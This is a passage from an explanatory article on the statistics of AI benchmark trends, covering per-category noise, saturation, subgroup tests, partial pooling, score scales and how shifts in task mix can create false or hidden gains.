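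A category with a large change can still contribute little to the average if it has few questions. Electromagnetism has the third-largest change in the table, but with 6 questions it moves the average by only a point. The gain survives a leave-one-out check unless a single category contributes as much as the whole gain or more.

Solid state physics contributes no gain because the smaller model already solved all 12 questions. A category with weight wₖ and score aₖ can add at most wₖ(100 − aₖ) points to the average, and this limit shrinks to zero as the score approaches 100%. A zero gain in a category that started at 100% means the score had no room to rise, so it isn't evidence that progress stopped.

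Saturation also changes the shape of a trend. If two equally weighted categories each gain 10 points a year, the average also gains 10. Once one of them reaches 100%, the average gains only 5 a year, even though the model is still improving at the same rate in the other. The nominal weights are still equal, but every change in the average now comes from the unsaturated category. Categories that are too hard have the same effect while their scores stay at zero. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the family, solved no questions in thermodynamics or in physics phenomena, and a slightly better model might also have scored zero on both.

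### Why real gains look inconsistent

The fall in electromagnetism was a single question out of six, which is too little evidence to conclude that the larger model knows less about the subject. Even the overall gain of 11.8 points has a 95% interval from about −1 to +25 if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. Requiring every category to rise, without allowing for noise, would mean rejecting most real improvements.

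Suppose a new model is truly 5 points better in each of ten categories, with 100 independent items per category and scores near 50%. The standard error of the difference between the two models' scores in one category is √(2 × 0.25/100), or 7.1 points, which is larger than the gain. In the normal approximation, which ignores exact ties, each category has about a 24% chance of appearing to fall. The probability that all ten appear to rise is only 0.76¹⁰, or about 6%. A typical table would show two or three categories falling, with changes ranging from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 16.

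The average, which uses all 1,000 items, is much more reliable than the individual category scores. Its standard error is 2.2 points, and it has only about a 1% chance of falling. The benchmark would need about 1,300 items in each of the ten categories to have a 95% chance that all ten rise.

Significance tests within categories don't solve the problem. In this example, each category has about an 11% chance of showing a statistically significant change at the 5% level. An analyst would on average find about one significant category in ten, and might report that the model improved in that category and not in the other nine, when it had improved equally in all ten. A category whose measured score did not change has a 95% interval from −14 to +14 points, which is compatible with a large gain or a large loss. To claim that a category did not change, an analyst needs an interval narrow enough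 to exclude any change that would matter.

Medical researchers know this mistake well. A 1994 paper, *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology*, warns that finding no significant difference between two treatments in one group of patients does not show that they are equivalent in that group, and that finding a significant difference in only one group does not show that the treatment effect differs between groups.

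Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, describes a trial of aspirin in about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks. After a month, 804 patients given aspirin had died of vascular causes, compared with 1,016 in a group of almost the same size without it. The researchers then split the patients by star sign and picked out the signs with the least promising results, Libra and Gemini. Patients born under those signs had 150 deaths with aspirin and 147 without, so the drug seemed useless for them. For Capricorns it seemed to halve the death rate. Peto advises that it is often better to estimate the effect in each subgroup from the overall proportional effect and give little weight to the subgroup's own result.

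Star signs have no plausible connection with aspirin, but developers train models for some categories and neglect others. A benchmark analyst therefore has more reason than Peto did to expect real differences between categories, though false ones are no less likely.

### Giving both models the same items

The easiest way to reduce the noise is to compare the models item by item. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* notes that unpaired data are uncommon in AI evaluation, because researchers usually give every model the same questions. If two models score 50% and 55% and their answers are unrelated, they will differ on half the items. Real models tend to fail on the same hard items, so they differ on fewer. Suppose that in each category of 100 items, the new model solves 10 that the old one failed and fails 5 that the old one solved. The gain is still 5 points, but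 its standard error is 3.8 points, compared with 7.1 if the answers were unrelated.

Each category then has about a 10% chance of appearing to fall, and all ten appear to rise about 36% of the time. This is six times as often as before, but an analyst who required all ten to rise would still reject a real, uniform gain most of the time.

### Tests for shared, differing and opposite effects

Statisticians have separate tests for whether performance changed at all across a set of categories, whether it changed by different amounts in different categories, and whether it rose in some and fell in others.

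The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test addresses the first. Suppose the newer model attempted nₖ items in category k and the older one n′ₖ, for a total of Nₖ, and the two models together solved mₖ. If they were equally good, the newer model would be expected to solve Eₖ = nₖmₖ/Nₖ of its items. The test compares this with Aₖ, the number it did solve:

X² = (Σ(Aₖ − Eₖ))² / ΣVₖ, where Vₖ = nₖn′ₖmₖ(Nₖ − mₖ) / (Nₖ²(Nₖ − 1)).

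If there is no change in any category, X² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Suppose the models solve 50 and 55 out of 100 different items in each of ten categories. Each category has an excess of 2.5 solved items and a variance of 12.5, so X² = 25²/125 = 5.0 and the p-value is 0.03. One category alone gives X² = 0.5 and a p-value of 0.48, so the ten categories together provide fairly good evidence of a change even though no single category does.

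If both models answered the same items, the corresponding calculation uses only the items that one model got right and the other got wrong. With 100 items gained and 50 lost across the ten categories, X² = (100 − 50)²/(100 + 50) = 16.7, and the p-value is below 0.0001.

The test compares results only within categories, so a change in the task mix can't produce a false result. In the example where the average rose 13.4 points while scores on both easy and hard tasks fell, 1,000 tasks at each date give a p-value of 0.17. The newer model solved fewer tasks than expected in both categories, so the data don't support an improvement and only weakly support a decline. The test can miss changes in opposite directions, because if half the categories rise and half fall by the same amount, the excesses cancel and X² is close to zero.

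A test for differing effects compares each category's change with the average change. The usual statistic is Σ((dₖ − d̄)/sₖ)², where dₖ is the change in category k, sₖ is its standard error, and d̄ is the average change, weighted toward the more precise categories. If the true change is the same in all K categories, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. For ten categories, noise alone gives a value of about 9, and a value above 16.9 is significant at the 5% level. The test often misses real differences. If five of the ten categories in the unpaired example truly gained 10 points and the other five gained nothing, it would detect the difference less than a third of the time.

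Differing amounts matter less than opposite directions. Gail and Simon, who in 1985 published a test for opposite effects in medical trials, observed that differences in size alone are usually of less clinical importance. According to the documentation in SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, the test works as follows:

1. Divide each category's change by its standard error and square the result.
2. Add up these squares separately for the categories that rose and for those that fell.
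3. Take the smaller sum, Q, and compute its p-value as Σ P(χ²ₕ > Q) × B(h), with h running from 1 to K − 1.

Here χ²ₕ is a chi-squared variable with h degrees of freedom, and B(h) is the probability of h heads in K − 1 tosses of a fair coin. Q is large only if there is strong evidence of both gains and losses, so one category with a huge gain can't make it significant on its own.

Suppose again that one category gains 10 points and another loses 5, with 200 different items per model in each and scores near 50%. Both changes have a standard error of 5. The test for differing effects gives a p-value of 0.03, so the two categories probably did not change by the same amount. In Gail and Simon's test for changes in opposite directions, the squares are 4 and 1, so Q is 1 and the p-value is 0.16. The true change behind the 5-point loss could easily be a small gain, in which case both categories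 improved. To establish at the 5% level that they moved in opposite directions, the benchmark would need about 540 items per model in each category.

*Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes this test as biased and not very powerful, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that all categories moved together. To support that claim, an analyst needs narrow intervals for the categories, not just the absence of a significant reversal.

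### Partial pooling

Tests give a verdict on the whole set of categories but no better estimate for any one of them. Partial pooling does. It is a compromise between analysing each category alone and giving all of them the average change. In its simplest form, the estimate for category k is

d̄ + B(dₖ − d̄), where B = τ²/(τ² + sₖ²),

and τ is the standard deviation of the true changes across categories. If the categories truly differ a lot, B is close to 1 and each keeps its own result. If they hardly differ, or if a category has few items, B is close to 0 and the estimate moves toward the average.

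An analyst can estimate τ from how much the variance of the observed changes exceeds the variance expected from noise. In the ten-category example, noise alone has a variance of 50. If the observed changes have a variance of 59, the remaining 9 is the estimate of τ², so τ = 3 points and B = 9/59, or about 0.15. If the average gain is 5 points and one category appears to have lost 6, the pooled estimate for that category is 5 + 0.15 × (−11) = +3.3 points. The category's own results give a 95% interval of about −20 to +8 points, and pooling narrows it to about −3 to +10. If τ were 10 points, the estimate would be −2.3, and the analyst would take the fall more seriously.

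*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends models of this kind for AI evaluations. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, and some of the institute's evaluations have fewer than 20 data points. It argues that analysing reasoning, coding and cybersecurity separately leads researchers to overstate one AI model's advantage in one domain. The paper's statistical models can pool results at several levels at once, so a low score on one reasoning test also lowers the estimate for another.

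Uneven category sizes make pooling more useful. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) applies a similar model to three tasks with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 items, and pooling reduces the noise that the smallest task adds to the average. Researchers can also use the data to decide whether to pool. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compares novices who had a language model with novices who had the internet on five laboratory tasks. The study fitted one model with separate effects for each task and another with partial pooling, then used the pooled model because it better predicted results left out of the fit.

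Pooling assumes that the analyst had no reason, before seeing the results, to expect one category to behave differently from the rest. If developers have stopped working on a category, pooling will pull its estimate toward the gains elsewhere and may hide the stagnation. A report should therefore give both the unpooled and pooled changes.

### Harmony, a measure of evenness

Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose a single number, called Harmony, for how well an average represents a model's performance across the subdomains of a benchmark. They group together questions for which a model's predicted answers have similar probability distributions. Each subdomain k then gets a closeness value

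cₖ = exp(−((aₖ − S)/b)²),

which is 1 if its score aₖ equals the average S and drops toward 0 as the two move apart. The bandwidth b sets how quickly this happens. It is 1.48 times the median distance of the subdomain scores from their own median, with a minimum of 2 points. Multiplying each cₖ by the subdomain's weight and rescaling the products to add up to one gives shares pₖ. Harmony is the entropy of these shares, divided by its maximum:

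H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log K.

It is 1 if all the shares are equal and close to 0 if one subdomain has nearly everything.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues computed Harmony for 36 models from five families on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They then rebalanced the benchmarks by removing questions that were too similar to others. They removed more from the less even benchmarks, so one with a Harmony of 0.9 loses about 7% of its questions and one with 0.5 loses about 24%. Accuracy hardly changed on the high-Harmony benchmarks but often shifted by a statistically significant amount on the low-Harmony ones. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, stayed comparatively stable, while scores on PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research, moved substantially.

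To test whether heavier pruning explained the larger shifts, the researchers repeated the experiment with the same share removed from every benchmark, from 10% to 50%. The pattern was the same, and removing more than about 30% made little further difference. Pruning changes the weights of the subdomains, so this is another example of the mix effect, which is largest where the subdomain scores are furthest apart.

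Harmony's definition limits its use as a check on trends. Because its bandwidth grows with the spread of the scores, three equally sized subdomains with scores of 58%, 60% and 62% have the same Harmony, 0.98, as three with scores of 40%, 60% and 80%. Uneven subdomain sizes lower Harmony even when the scores are identical. If three subdomains all have a score of 60% but contain 80%, 10% and 10% of the questions, Harmony is only 0.58, although the average equals each subdomain's score whatever the weights. Uzunoğlu and colleagues intend the measure to combine size and performance, and they recommend it as a supplement to subdomain scores.

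Harmony also describes scores at one date, while consistency concerns changes in scores, and the two can differ. Qwen3-8B scores higher than Qwen3-4B on IFEval, 80.1 to 76.3, but its Harmony is slightly lower, 0.799 to 0.818. During the training of two OLMo 2 models, Harmony dipped and then rose steadily while average accuracy changed only slightly, so the average did not show the change in how performance was distributed.

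Small subdomains can make performance look less even than it is. Harmony is lower for college physics than for college biology, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues point out that Qwen3-4B beats the larger Qwen3-14B in special relativity and electromagnetism. Those leads are two questions out of 14 and one out of 6.

### A stable average over unstable items

Results for individual items can change from one run to the next, even with the same models and questions. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, measured this on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares two models' answers to each prompt. In October 2026, she had GPT-4.1 repeatedly judge the same pairs of answers to 500 prompts, with the randomness setting at zero. Three identical runs gave the candidate model scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. The outcome (win, tie or loss) differed between any two of these runs for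 an average of 21.2% of the prompts.

The average stayed stable because the changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, the judge's scores changed on 105 prompts, moving toward the candidate on 56 and toward its opponent on 49. Most of the changes were in close contests. Scores changed on a rerun for 43% of the prompts that the judge had scored as exactly tied, compared with about 5% of those with a clear winner.

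Changes in the judge's verdicts cancel out less in small categories. Suppose each change is worth half a win and is equally likely to go either way. Then 105 changes among 500 prompts move the overall score by about √105 × 0.5/500, or 1 point, which is close to what Yorke observed. At the same rate, a category of 50 prompts would have about 10 changes and move by about 3 points. The judge alone causes this noise, even when the models stay the same. An analyst can measure it by running the same evaluation twice and reduce it by averaging several runs.

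When Yorke told the judge to put accuracy first, the average score fell by only 0.5 points, but 26.9% of outcomes changed. When she asked for a verdict without reasoning, the score fell by 4.1 points and 41.6% of outcomes changed, mostly because the judge called many more ties. A small change in an average therefore doesn't show that few outcomes changed. Yorke recommends repeating each setup and reporting both the score and how many individual outcomes change.

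### Whether points are equal units

All of the checks on size depend on a percentage point meaning the same thing in every category, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does. Going from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of the failures, while going from 90% to 95% removes half of them, even though it is a smaller gain in points.

A common alternative is the log-odds scale, which replaces a score p with ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, a rise from 90% to 95% (0.75 units) is larger than a rise from 50% to 60% (0.41 units), although it is smaller in percentage points. The choice of scale can also change whether the average rises or falls. Suppose one category rises from 50% to 60% while another falls from 95% to 90%. The average rises in percentage points if the first category has more than a third of the weight, but it rises in log-odds only if that category has more than 65%. With equal weights,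 the average rises by 2.5 percentage points but falls by 0.17 log-odds units.

Tests for differing effects have the same weakness. White and Elbourne (2005), in *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, discuss a trial of ultrasound scans for infants with suspected hip problems. Among infants whose doctors strongly suspected a problem, 97% went on to have treatment without the scan and 68% with it. Among the others, 32% did without the scan and 28% with it. The difference in the scan's effect between the two groups is highly significant when measured in percentage points or odds, but not when measured as a ratio of risks (p = 0.14).

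White and Elbourne note that a change of scale can usually remove differences in the size of changes but can never make opposite changes agree in direction. Any scale that gives better scores higher numbers preserves the sign of each category's change. So if no category fell, the average can't fall under any fixed weights on any such scale, even if each category has its own scale. Changes of similar size on one scale, however, can differ in size on another. For example, a gain of 5 points in every category is uneven in log-odds unless the categories started from similar scores.

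Log-odds have practical drawbacks too. Scores of 0% and 100% have no finite log-odds, so an analyst has to adjust them, for example by adding half a success and half a failure. Scores near either end are also noisier on this scale. With 100 items, the standard error of a log-odds score is 0.20 at 50% and 0.46 at 95%. Switching to log-odds therefore gives nearly saturated categories more influence where their scores are least precise.

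There is also no reason to think that log-odds are the true units of ability. Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that item-response models, which use this scale, get equal intervals by assuming a particular curve, and that other curves can fit benchmark data just as well. He thinks scores can usually show which of two models is better but not by how much. The last fraction of a percent may matter most for an autopilot, while a system that makes scientific discoveries could be transformative even if it rarely succeeds.

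That argument is strong against claims about the size or acceleration of progress in general. It is weaker for someone with a specific use in mind, because the use can determine the unit of measurement. For example, a company that pays staff to correct every failed task can count failures. A percentage point is then worth the same in two categories if they have the same number of tasks and each failure costs the same to correct. For tests of whether effects differ across groups, White and Elbourne advise choosing the scale on which the effect is most likely to be equal, and doing so before seeing the data.

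## Choosing the categories and deciding whether to adjust

The division into categories is also a choice, and it affects how much a rise in every category proves. When every category score goes up, it is natural to conclude that the models improved. Leaving noise aside, the conclusion follows if four things are true:

1. The categories cover all the items at both dates.
2. The items in each category are equally hard at both dates.
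3. The testing conditions are the same at both dates.
4. The analyst fixed the categories before seeing the results.

Each of these can fail while every category score rises.

Coverage is the easiest to check. If the category scores, multiplied by their weights, don't add up to the published average, something is missing from the table. Suppose the categories include 80% of the items and each gains 3 points, but the score on the remaining 20% falls by 15. The average then drops by 0.6 points (0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 15), although the table shows only gains. Items might be missing because they have no label, or because nobody reports the results for an "other" group.

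### Changes in the mix inside a category

It is harder to check that items stay equally hard. Suppose a benchmark's coding category contains debugging tasks and requests for new features.

| | Share of coding, first date | Score, first date | Share of coding, second date | Score, second date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 25% | 80% | 45% | 78% |
| New features | 75% | 40% | 55% | 38% |
| All coding | 100% | 50% | 100% | 56% |

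The coding score rises 6 points, from 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40 = 50 to 0.45 × 78 + 0.55 × 38 = 56, even though the model gets worse at both kinds of task. An analyst who knows about the two kinds could use Kitagawa's method to split the rise into −2 points from the scores and +8 from the mix. Anyone else would record a within-category gain of 6 points. If the mathematics score also rose, a reference mix for coding and mathematics would not reveal the problem, because it fixes coding's share of the test but not debugging's share of the coding tasks.

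Success rates differ enough between types of coding task that the task mix can noticeably change an average score. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tests coding agents on long tasks in which they keep building on their own code. Pooled over all models, agents fully solve the task in 15.0% of attempts at optimization, 13.9% at migration, 5.1% at new features and 2.9% at version upgrades. Moving a quarter of the total weight from version upgrades to optimization would add 3 points to the pooled rate, on a benchmark where most models score below 18%.

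The mix of real coding work also changes quickly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) classifies about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. If the success rate for those sessions were 40 percentage points higher than for the rest, as in the invented example, this shift alone would have lowered the overall success rate by 5.6 points.

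Dividing the items by difficulty may not solve the problem, because people can't always predict which items will be hard for models. *EmailBench* (2026), a test of office tasks, labelled each task basic, intermediate or complex. Both models whose results it breaks down by label did best on the intermediate tasks and worst on the basic ones. The number of applications a task involved predicted difficulty better. GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 34.4% on tasks with one application to 0% on tasks with four, though only seven tasks involved four.

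Analysts can also define difficulty by how models perform. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses a task's median solve rate across a set of models. These labels depend on which models the study includes, so a task that counted as hard in 2025 may count as easy once newer models are added. An analyst comparing two dates should use the same models to measure the difficulty of both sets of items. Even one unchanged model is useful. If it scores 50% on the old coding items and 58% on the new ones, the new ones are easier for it, whatever their labels.

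### How far to divide

Debugging is a mixture of programming languages, codebase sizes and kinds of error, so the same objection can be raised again at each level of division. Pearl describes a model with five additional variables in which adjusting for each one in turn reverses the result again. In his simpler illustration, students who smoke get higher grades than nonsmokers overall, lower grades than nonsmokers of the same age, and higher grades than nonsmokers of the same age and parental income. The correct answer also alternates as variables are added, so the finest division is not necessarily the best.

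Benchmark categories can be divided no further than single items. If both models answered the same items, each item can be its own category, and there is no mix left to change. If the items differ, single-item categories would each have results from only one date, so the analyst has to use broader categories to make a comparison. *A Fruitful Resolution to Simpson's Paradox via Multiresolution Inference* separates three problems: finding the ideal division, approximating it at a level of detail people can work with, and estimating the result from the data available. Small categories make estimation harder because their scores are noisy.

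An analyst can also calculate how large a hidden change in the mix would have to be to explain a rise. Such a change can add at most G × m points to a category score, where m is the share of weight that moves and G is the gap between the highest and lowest scores of the hidden groups, averaged over the two dates. In the coding example, G is 40 points and m is 0.2, which gives the 8 points found above. With the same gap, 15% of the weight would have to move to produce a false rise of 6 points, and 75% to produce one of 30 points. A hidden change in the mix can therefore plausibly explain a small rise, but usually not a large one.

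Randomly assigning items to each year's test would remove the need to choose categories and adjust for task mix. For example, maintainers could write 2,000 items, use a random half this year and keep the other half secret until next year. The shares of debugging, new features and any kind of task nobody thought to label would then differ only by chance, and each score's standard error already accounts for this variation. Random assignment would not guarantee equal testing conditions or show whether the 2,000 items represent the tasks people care about.

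The randomization also has to cover the comparison being made. In its experiments with programmers, METR randomized the use of AI but not the choice of tasks, and it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speedup had grown since early 2025.

When the task mix is identical, the change in the average score stays within the range of the category changes, but the ratio of the odds of success can fall outside the range of the category ratios, according to a theorem by Good and Mittal that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites. Suppose two equally weighted categories rise from 20% to 50% and from 80% to 94.1%. The odds of success quadruple in each, but the average rises from 50% to 72.1%, which multiplies the overall odds by only about 2.6. An analyst who compared these ratios might wrongly suspect that the mix had changed.

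### Testing conditions that raise every score

McFadyen and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, show how easily scores in every category can rise without a better model. They gave six models larger token budgets (a token is a short piece of text that a model reads or writes) and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain across the models, in points. The first column of gains is from using the larger budget instead of the typical published one, and the second is from counting a model's best submission instead of its first.

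| Benchmark | Subject | Larger token budget | Repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | +11.7 | +6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | +11.9 | +17.3 |
| TerminalBench | Software | +1.3 | +10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | +0.3 | +14.4 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | +0.3 | +14.2 |

All ten numbers are positive, partly because of the scoring. A model keeps the credit for its best submission, so more tokens and attempts can't lower its score. Some of the gains are imprecise, since the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. But an analyst who compared an old result from a single attempt with a new one from many attempts would see large gains in mathematics, medicine and software, even though the items and weights hadn't changed.

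Keeping conditions identical removes this false trend, but the size of the true one still depends on which conditions the analyst picks. Newer models generally make better use of a large budget, so testing at a small fixed budget can understate progress. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations over a wide range of matched budgets.

### Categories chosen after the results

Suppose two models answer the same 100 items. The newer one solves 20 that the older one failed, and fails 10 that the older one solved. An analyst who has seen the results can form ten categories of ten items, each with two of the gains and one of the losses, and report that every category rose by 10 points. Another analyst can group the ten losses together and report a category that fell from 100% to 0%. Both reports would be accurate, but the analysts could choose the categories to produce the result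 they wanted. Fixing the categories before seeing the results prevents this.

The rule has a drawback, because some important groups are discovered only during the analysis. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied 26,958 conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 to 2025 and rated how skilfully each user worked with the AI. The share of moderately skilled users seemed to decline over time. While exploring the data, they found 4,335 conversations that used variations of one viral prompt for Midjourney, an image generator. Nearly all of these counted as moderately skilled, and almost none occurred after September 2024, so the apparent decline came from people no longer using that prompt.

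They also found 1,654 conversations that seemed to come from an automated chat agent. They removed both groups for most of their analysis but plotted the trends with and without them, and they say neither version is the only right one. This is a sensible way to treat a category discovered late, though applying the category to new data would be a stronger test.

Categories that depend on whether a model succeeded are more dangerous because they can make an unchanged model seem to improve or decline. If a model that solves each task half the time repeats the full set, it scores about 50% both times. But its score rises from 0% to about 50% on the tasks it failed the first time, and falls from 100% to about 50% on the tasks it solved. This effect, called regression to the mean, also occurs when a common subset is made up of an older model's failures.

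The effect is smaller when a model fails the same tasks every time. *Multi-step SWE* gave each model four attempts at each of 69 tasks. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 10.1% of its attempts but solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once. Its 28 successes were spread over 19 tasks, so one attempt at the whole set solves 7 tasks on average and fails 62. The other three attempts solve 12 of those 62 at least once, an apparent improvement from 0% to 19% on the failed tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 17.8% of its attempts and was more consistent about which tasks it solved. The same calculation gives it an apparent improvement from 0% to only 8%. A test built from each model's past failures would therefore show more improvement for Gemini 4 Argon, although it is the less reliable model.

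Developers build tests in this way, by looking for items that existing models get wrong. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, uses wrong answers that weak models tend to rate as plausible. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) compared eight training runs of a small model that differed only in their random starting point. After adjusting for difficulty, it found about three times as much noise in HellaSwag items as in MMLU items. Some of the failures that make such a test look hard are therefore probably bad luck, and later models will score higher on those items even if they are no better. Here too, rerunning the older model on the chosen items removes the false gain.

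Analyzing only the tasks a model solves can also hide progress. McFadyen and colleagues measured how many tokens each model needed for the tasks it solved. Newer models solve harder tasks, which may take more tokens, so they could look less efficient than they are. They repeated the analysis on the tasks that every model solved and found the same overall pattern.

### Fixed mix or actual mix

An analyst with perfect categories still has to decide whether to hold the mix constant. Pearl argues that this depends on what caused what, and can't be settled from the data. He cites a 1981 paper in which Lindley and Novick interpreted the same numbers in two ways. In the first, the numbers describe a treatment, recovery and the patients' gender. Treatment doesn't change gender, so the separate figures for men and women are the right ones to use. In the second, a plant's colour replaces treatment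 and its height replaces gender. Colour affects height, so the combined figures are the right ones to use.

Pearl's rule for estimating the effect of X on Y is to adjust for a third variable Z if X does not affect Z and Z blocks every path that links X and Y without being part of X's effect. For a benchmark, X is the model, Y is success and Z is the kind of task. If maintainers added easy items in the year a new model came out, the date links the new model to easier items, which raise its score. Holding the task mix constant removes this link, which is unrelated to the model's ability.

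Judging whether a model got better requires a fixed task mix, but measuring how often users now succeed requires the actual mix, because their success rate depends on the tasks they bring. If people start using a chatbot mainly for simple requests, they really do succeed more often, even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

Sometimes a better model changes the task mix, because maintainers retire items that models have learned to solve and users bring harder tasks that the new model can handle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a medical example with the same structure. Birth control pills promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood, but they also prevent pregnancy, which itself causes clots. A researcher must hold pregnancy constant to isolate the effect through the blood chemical, but should not do so when measuring the pill's net effect on clotting. Similarly, a better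 model raises success on any given task but may lower overall success by leading users to bring harder ones. An analyst who wants to know how good the model is needs only the effect on given tasks, and should therefore still use a fixed mix.

Some statisticians reject the claim that causal reasoning is the only way to resolve the paradox. *Revisiting Simpson's Paradox* (2016) treats it as a sign that the statistical model does not fit the data, and quotes the view that the combined and separate figures both deserve scrutiny, whether or not the third variable is a cause. This is good advice for exploring data, and an analyst can follow it by publishing both versions. But it does not settle which version answers a particular question, and Pearl's approach is more useful for that.

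### When better models attract harder tasks

Some evidence suggests that users do respond to better models in this way. Melas-Kyriazi, in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, describes a study by Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, and an economist at the University of Chicago. It covers developers at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026, during which two much stronger models came out. Low-complexity requests grew by 22% and high-complexity ones by 68%. The study had no comparison group without the new models, so other causes may have contributed.

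The next table applies those growth rates to invented starting numbers and success rates.

| | Requests before | Success before | Requests after | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100 | 90% | 122 | 92% |
| Complex | 100 | 50% | 168 | 54% |
| All | 200 | 70% | 290 | 70% |

The new model is better at both kinds of request, by an average of 3 points when the two are weighted equally. The overall success rate is unchanged, but users now complete about 203 requests instead of 140, or 45% more, and most of the additional successes are on complex work. A company that tracked only the overall success rate would see no benefit from the upgrade.

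Timing may help to separate the two effects. Cursor's developers at first did more work of the same complexity and moved to harder tasks only after four to six weeks. Comparing the weeks just before and after a release would therefore mostly reflect the model, and later comparisons would also reflect the users' response.

The task mix does not always become harder. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that the average task on Claude.ai, its chat service, had shifted toward slightly lower-paid work as people found more uses for it. Coding was also moving from the chat service to more automated tools. A product's success rate can therefore change because users have moved some of their tasks to other tools.

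Potts and Sudhof found a similar pattern among users of different skill. Conversations with the most skilled users had at least one sign of failure 64% of the time, compared with 24% for the least skilled. But the most skilled users also brought harder tasks, with an average complexity of 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled. In a regression controlling for complexity, conversation length and subject, more skilled users were more likely to succeed.

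The reversal is plausible, but two features of the study weaken the evidence for it. Skilled users complain more when the AI goes wrong, which makes their failures easier to detect. And the language model that rated each task's complexity read the whole conversation, including how it ended, so it may have rated a task as harder because the AI struggled with it. If so, adjusting for complexity would partly adjust for the outcome.

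Differences in user skill can also be mistaken for a model's effect, even when comparing tasks of the same kind. If a new model attracts skilled users with hard tasks, success on hard tasks can rise because of the users. In its study of coding sessions, Anthropic compared people doing the same kind of work, of similar estimated value, in the same month. Those it rated as novices had verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. A change in who uses a product could therefore move its success rate by several points within every category of task.

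### Whether to publish one score

A fixed mix still requires weights, which some researchers prefer not to choose. Nissim, Croce and colleagues (2025) present CALAMITA, a benchmark with 95 subtasks, in *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian*. Some subtasks measure the share of correct answers, while others measure how closely a translation or summary matches a reference text. A gain of 0.1 means something different on each measure, and the researchers call a single composite score "neither meaningful nor informative".

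Their results include an example of what a composite would hide. The larger of two Llama 3.1 models scores 0.87 on recognizing when a neutral word is used as an insult, and the smaller one scores 0.21. The larger model scores 0.41 on detecting misogyny, and the smaller one scores 0.84. An equal average puts the larger model ahead, 0.64 to 0.52, so a reader who relied on it to choose a misogyny detector would pick the worse model.

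Nissim and colleagues still report eight averages, one for each ability, such as factual knowledge or summarization, and give the subtasks in each ability equal weight. An ability can combine different measures, so their objection applies to some of these averages too. They also rescale the scores on each subtask so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1. This puts all the measures on one scale but makes every score depend on the other models. If three models score 60, 70 and 80, the model with 70 gets 0.5. Adding a fourth model that scores 40 raises that to 0.75. Rescaled scores are therefore unsuitable for tracking a trend on a benchmark that keeps adding models, as CALAMITA plans to.

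Haupt and colleagues take the opposite approach and try to derive the right weights. They start from the fact that developers work to raise whatever a benchmark rewards. Suppose a benchmark has a single item with weight v, and a developer's effort a raises performance by Aa at a cost of ½Ca². The developer gains vAa from a higher score, so the most profitable effort is vA/C, which raises performance by xv, where x = A²/C measures how easily the item improves. If each unit of performance is worth w to society, s is the variance of the noise in the score and r is the developer's aversion to risk, the total benefit is

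wxv − ½xv² − ½rsv².

The three terms are the value of the improvement, the cost of the effort and the cost of the risk. The benefit is greatest at

v = xw / (x + rs).

An item's weight is close to its social value w if the item is easy to improve and precisely measured, and lower if it is hard to improve or noisily measured. With w = 1 and r = 1, an item with x = 4 and s = 1 gets a weight of 0.8, while one with x = 1 and s = 4 gets 0.2. For many items, the same formula holds with matrices instead of single numbers.

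To estimate w, Haupt and colleagues used a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they wanted AI to take over or help with. They used a language model to match benchmark items to kinds of work. In a sample of 317 items, each of the 52 mathematics items ranked below at least one general-knowledge item on both desired automation and desired assistance. The researchers acknowledge that workers' wishes leave out consumers, students and scientific progress, and the low value of mathematics depends heavily on the choice to use those wishes. They estimated cost and noise from models far smaller than today's best. They have not yet calculated a complete set of weights, so their proposal offers a way to find weak items but not a rival score.

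The argument for a composite score is that people will compare models by some overall impression anyway, and explicit weights can at least be criticized. This is persuasive when the items share a unit, such as tasks solved, and someone states what the weights are for. It is weaker for a collection like CALAMITA, where there is no available way to convert one measure into another.

Haupt and colleagues propose their weights to steer developers rather than to measure progress. In the numerical example above, both items have a social value of 1, so a measure of social benefit should weight them equally, but the formula gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The weights would also change over time. Once models solve nearly every case of some kind, further improvement becomes difficult, which lowers x and therefore the weight. A benchmark designer who recalculated the weights every year would bring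 the mix effect back into the trend and would have to publish a second series with fixed weights to show whether models had improved.

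## Task mix in METR's time-horizon trend

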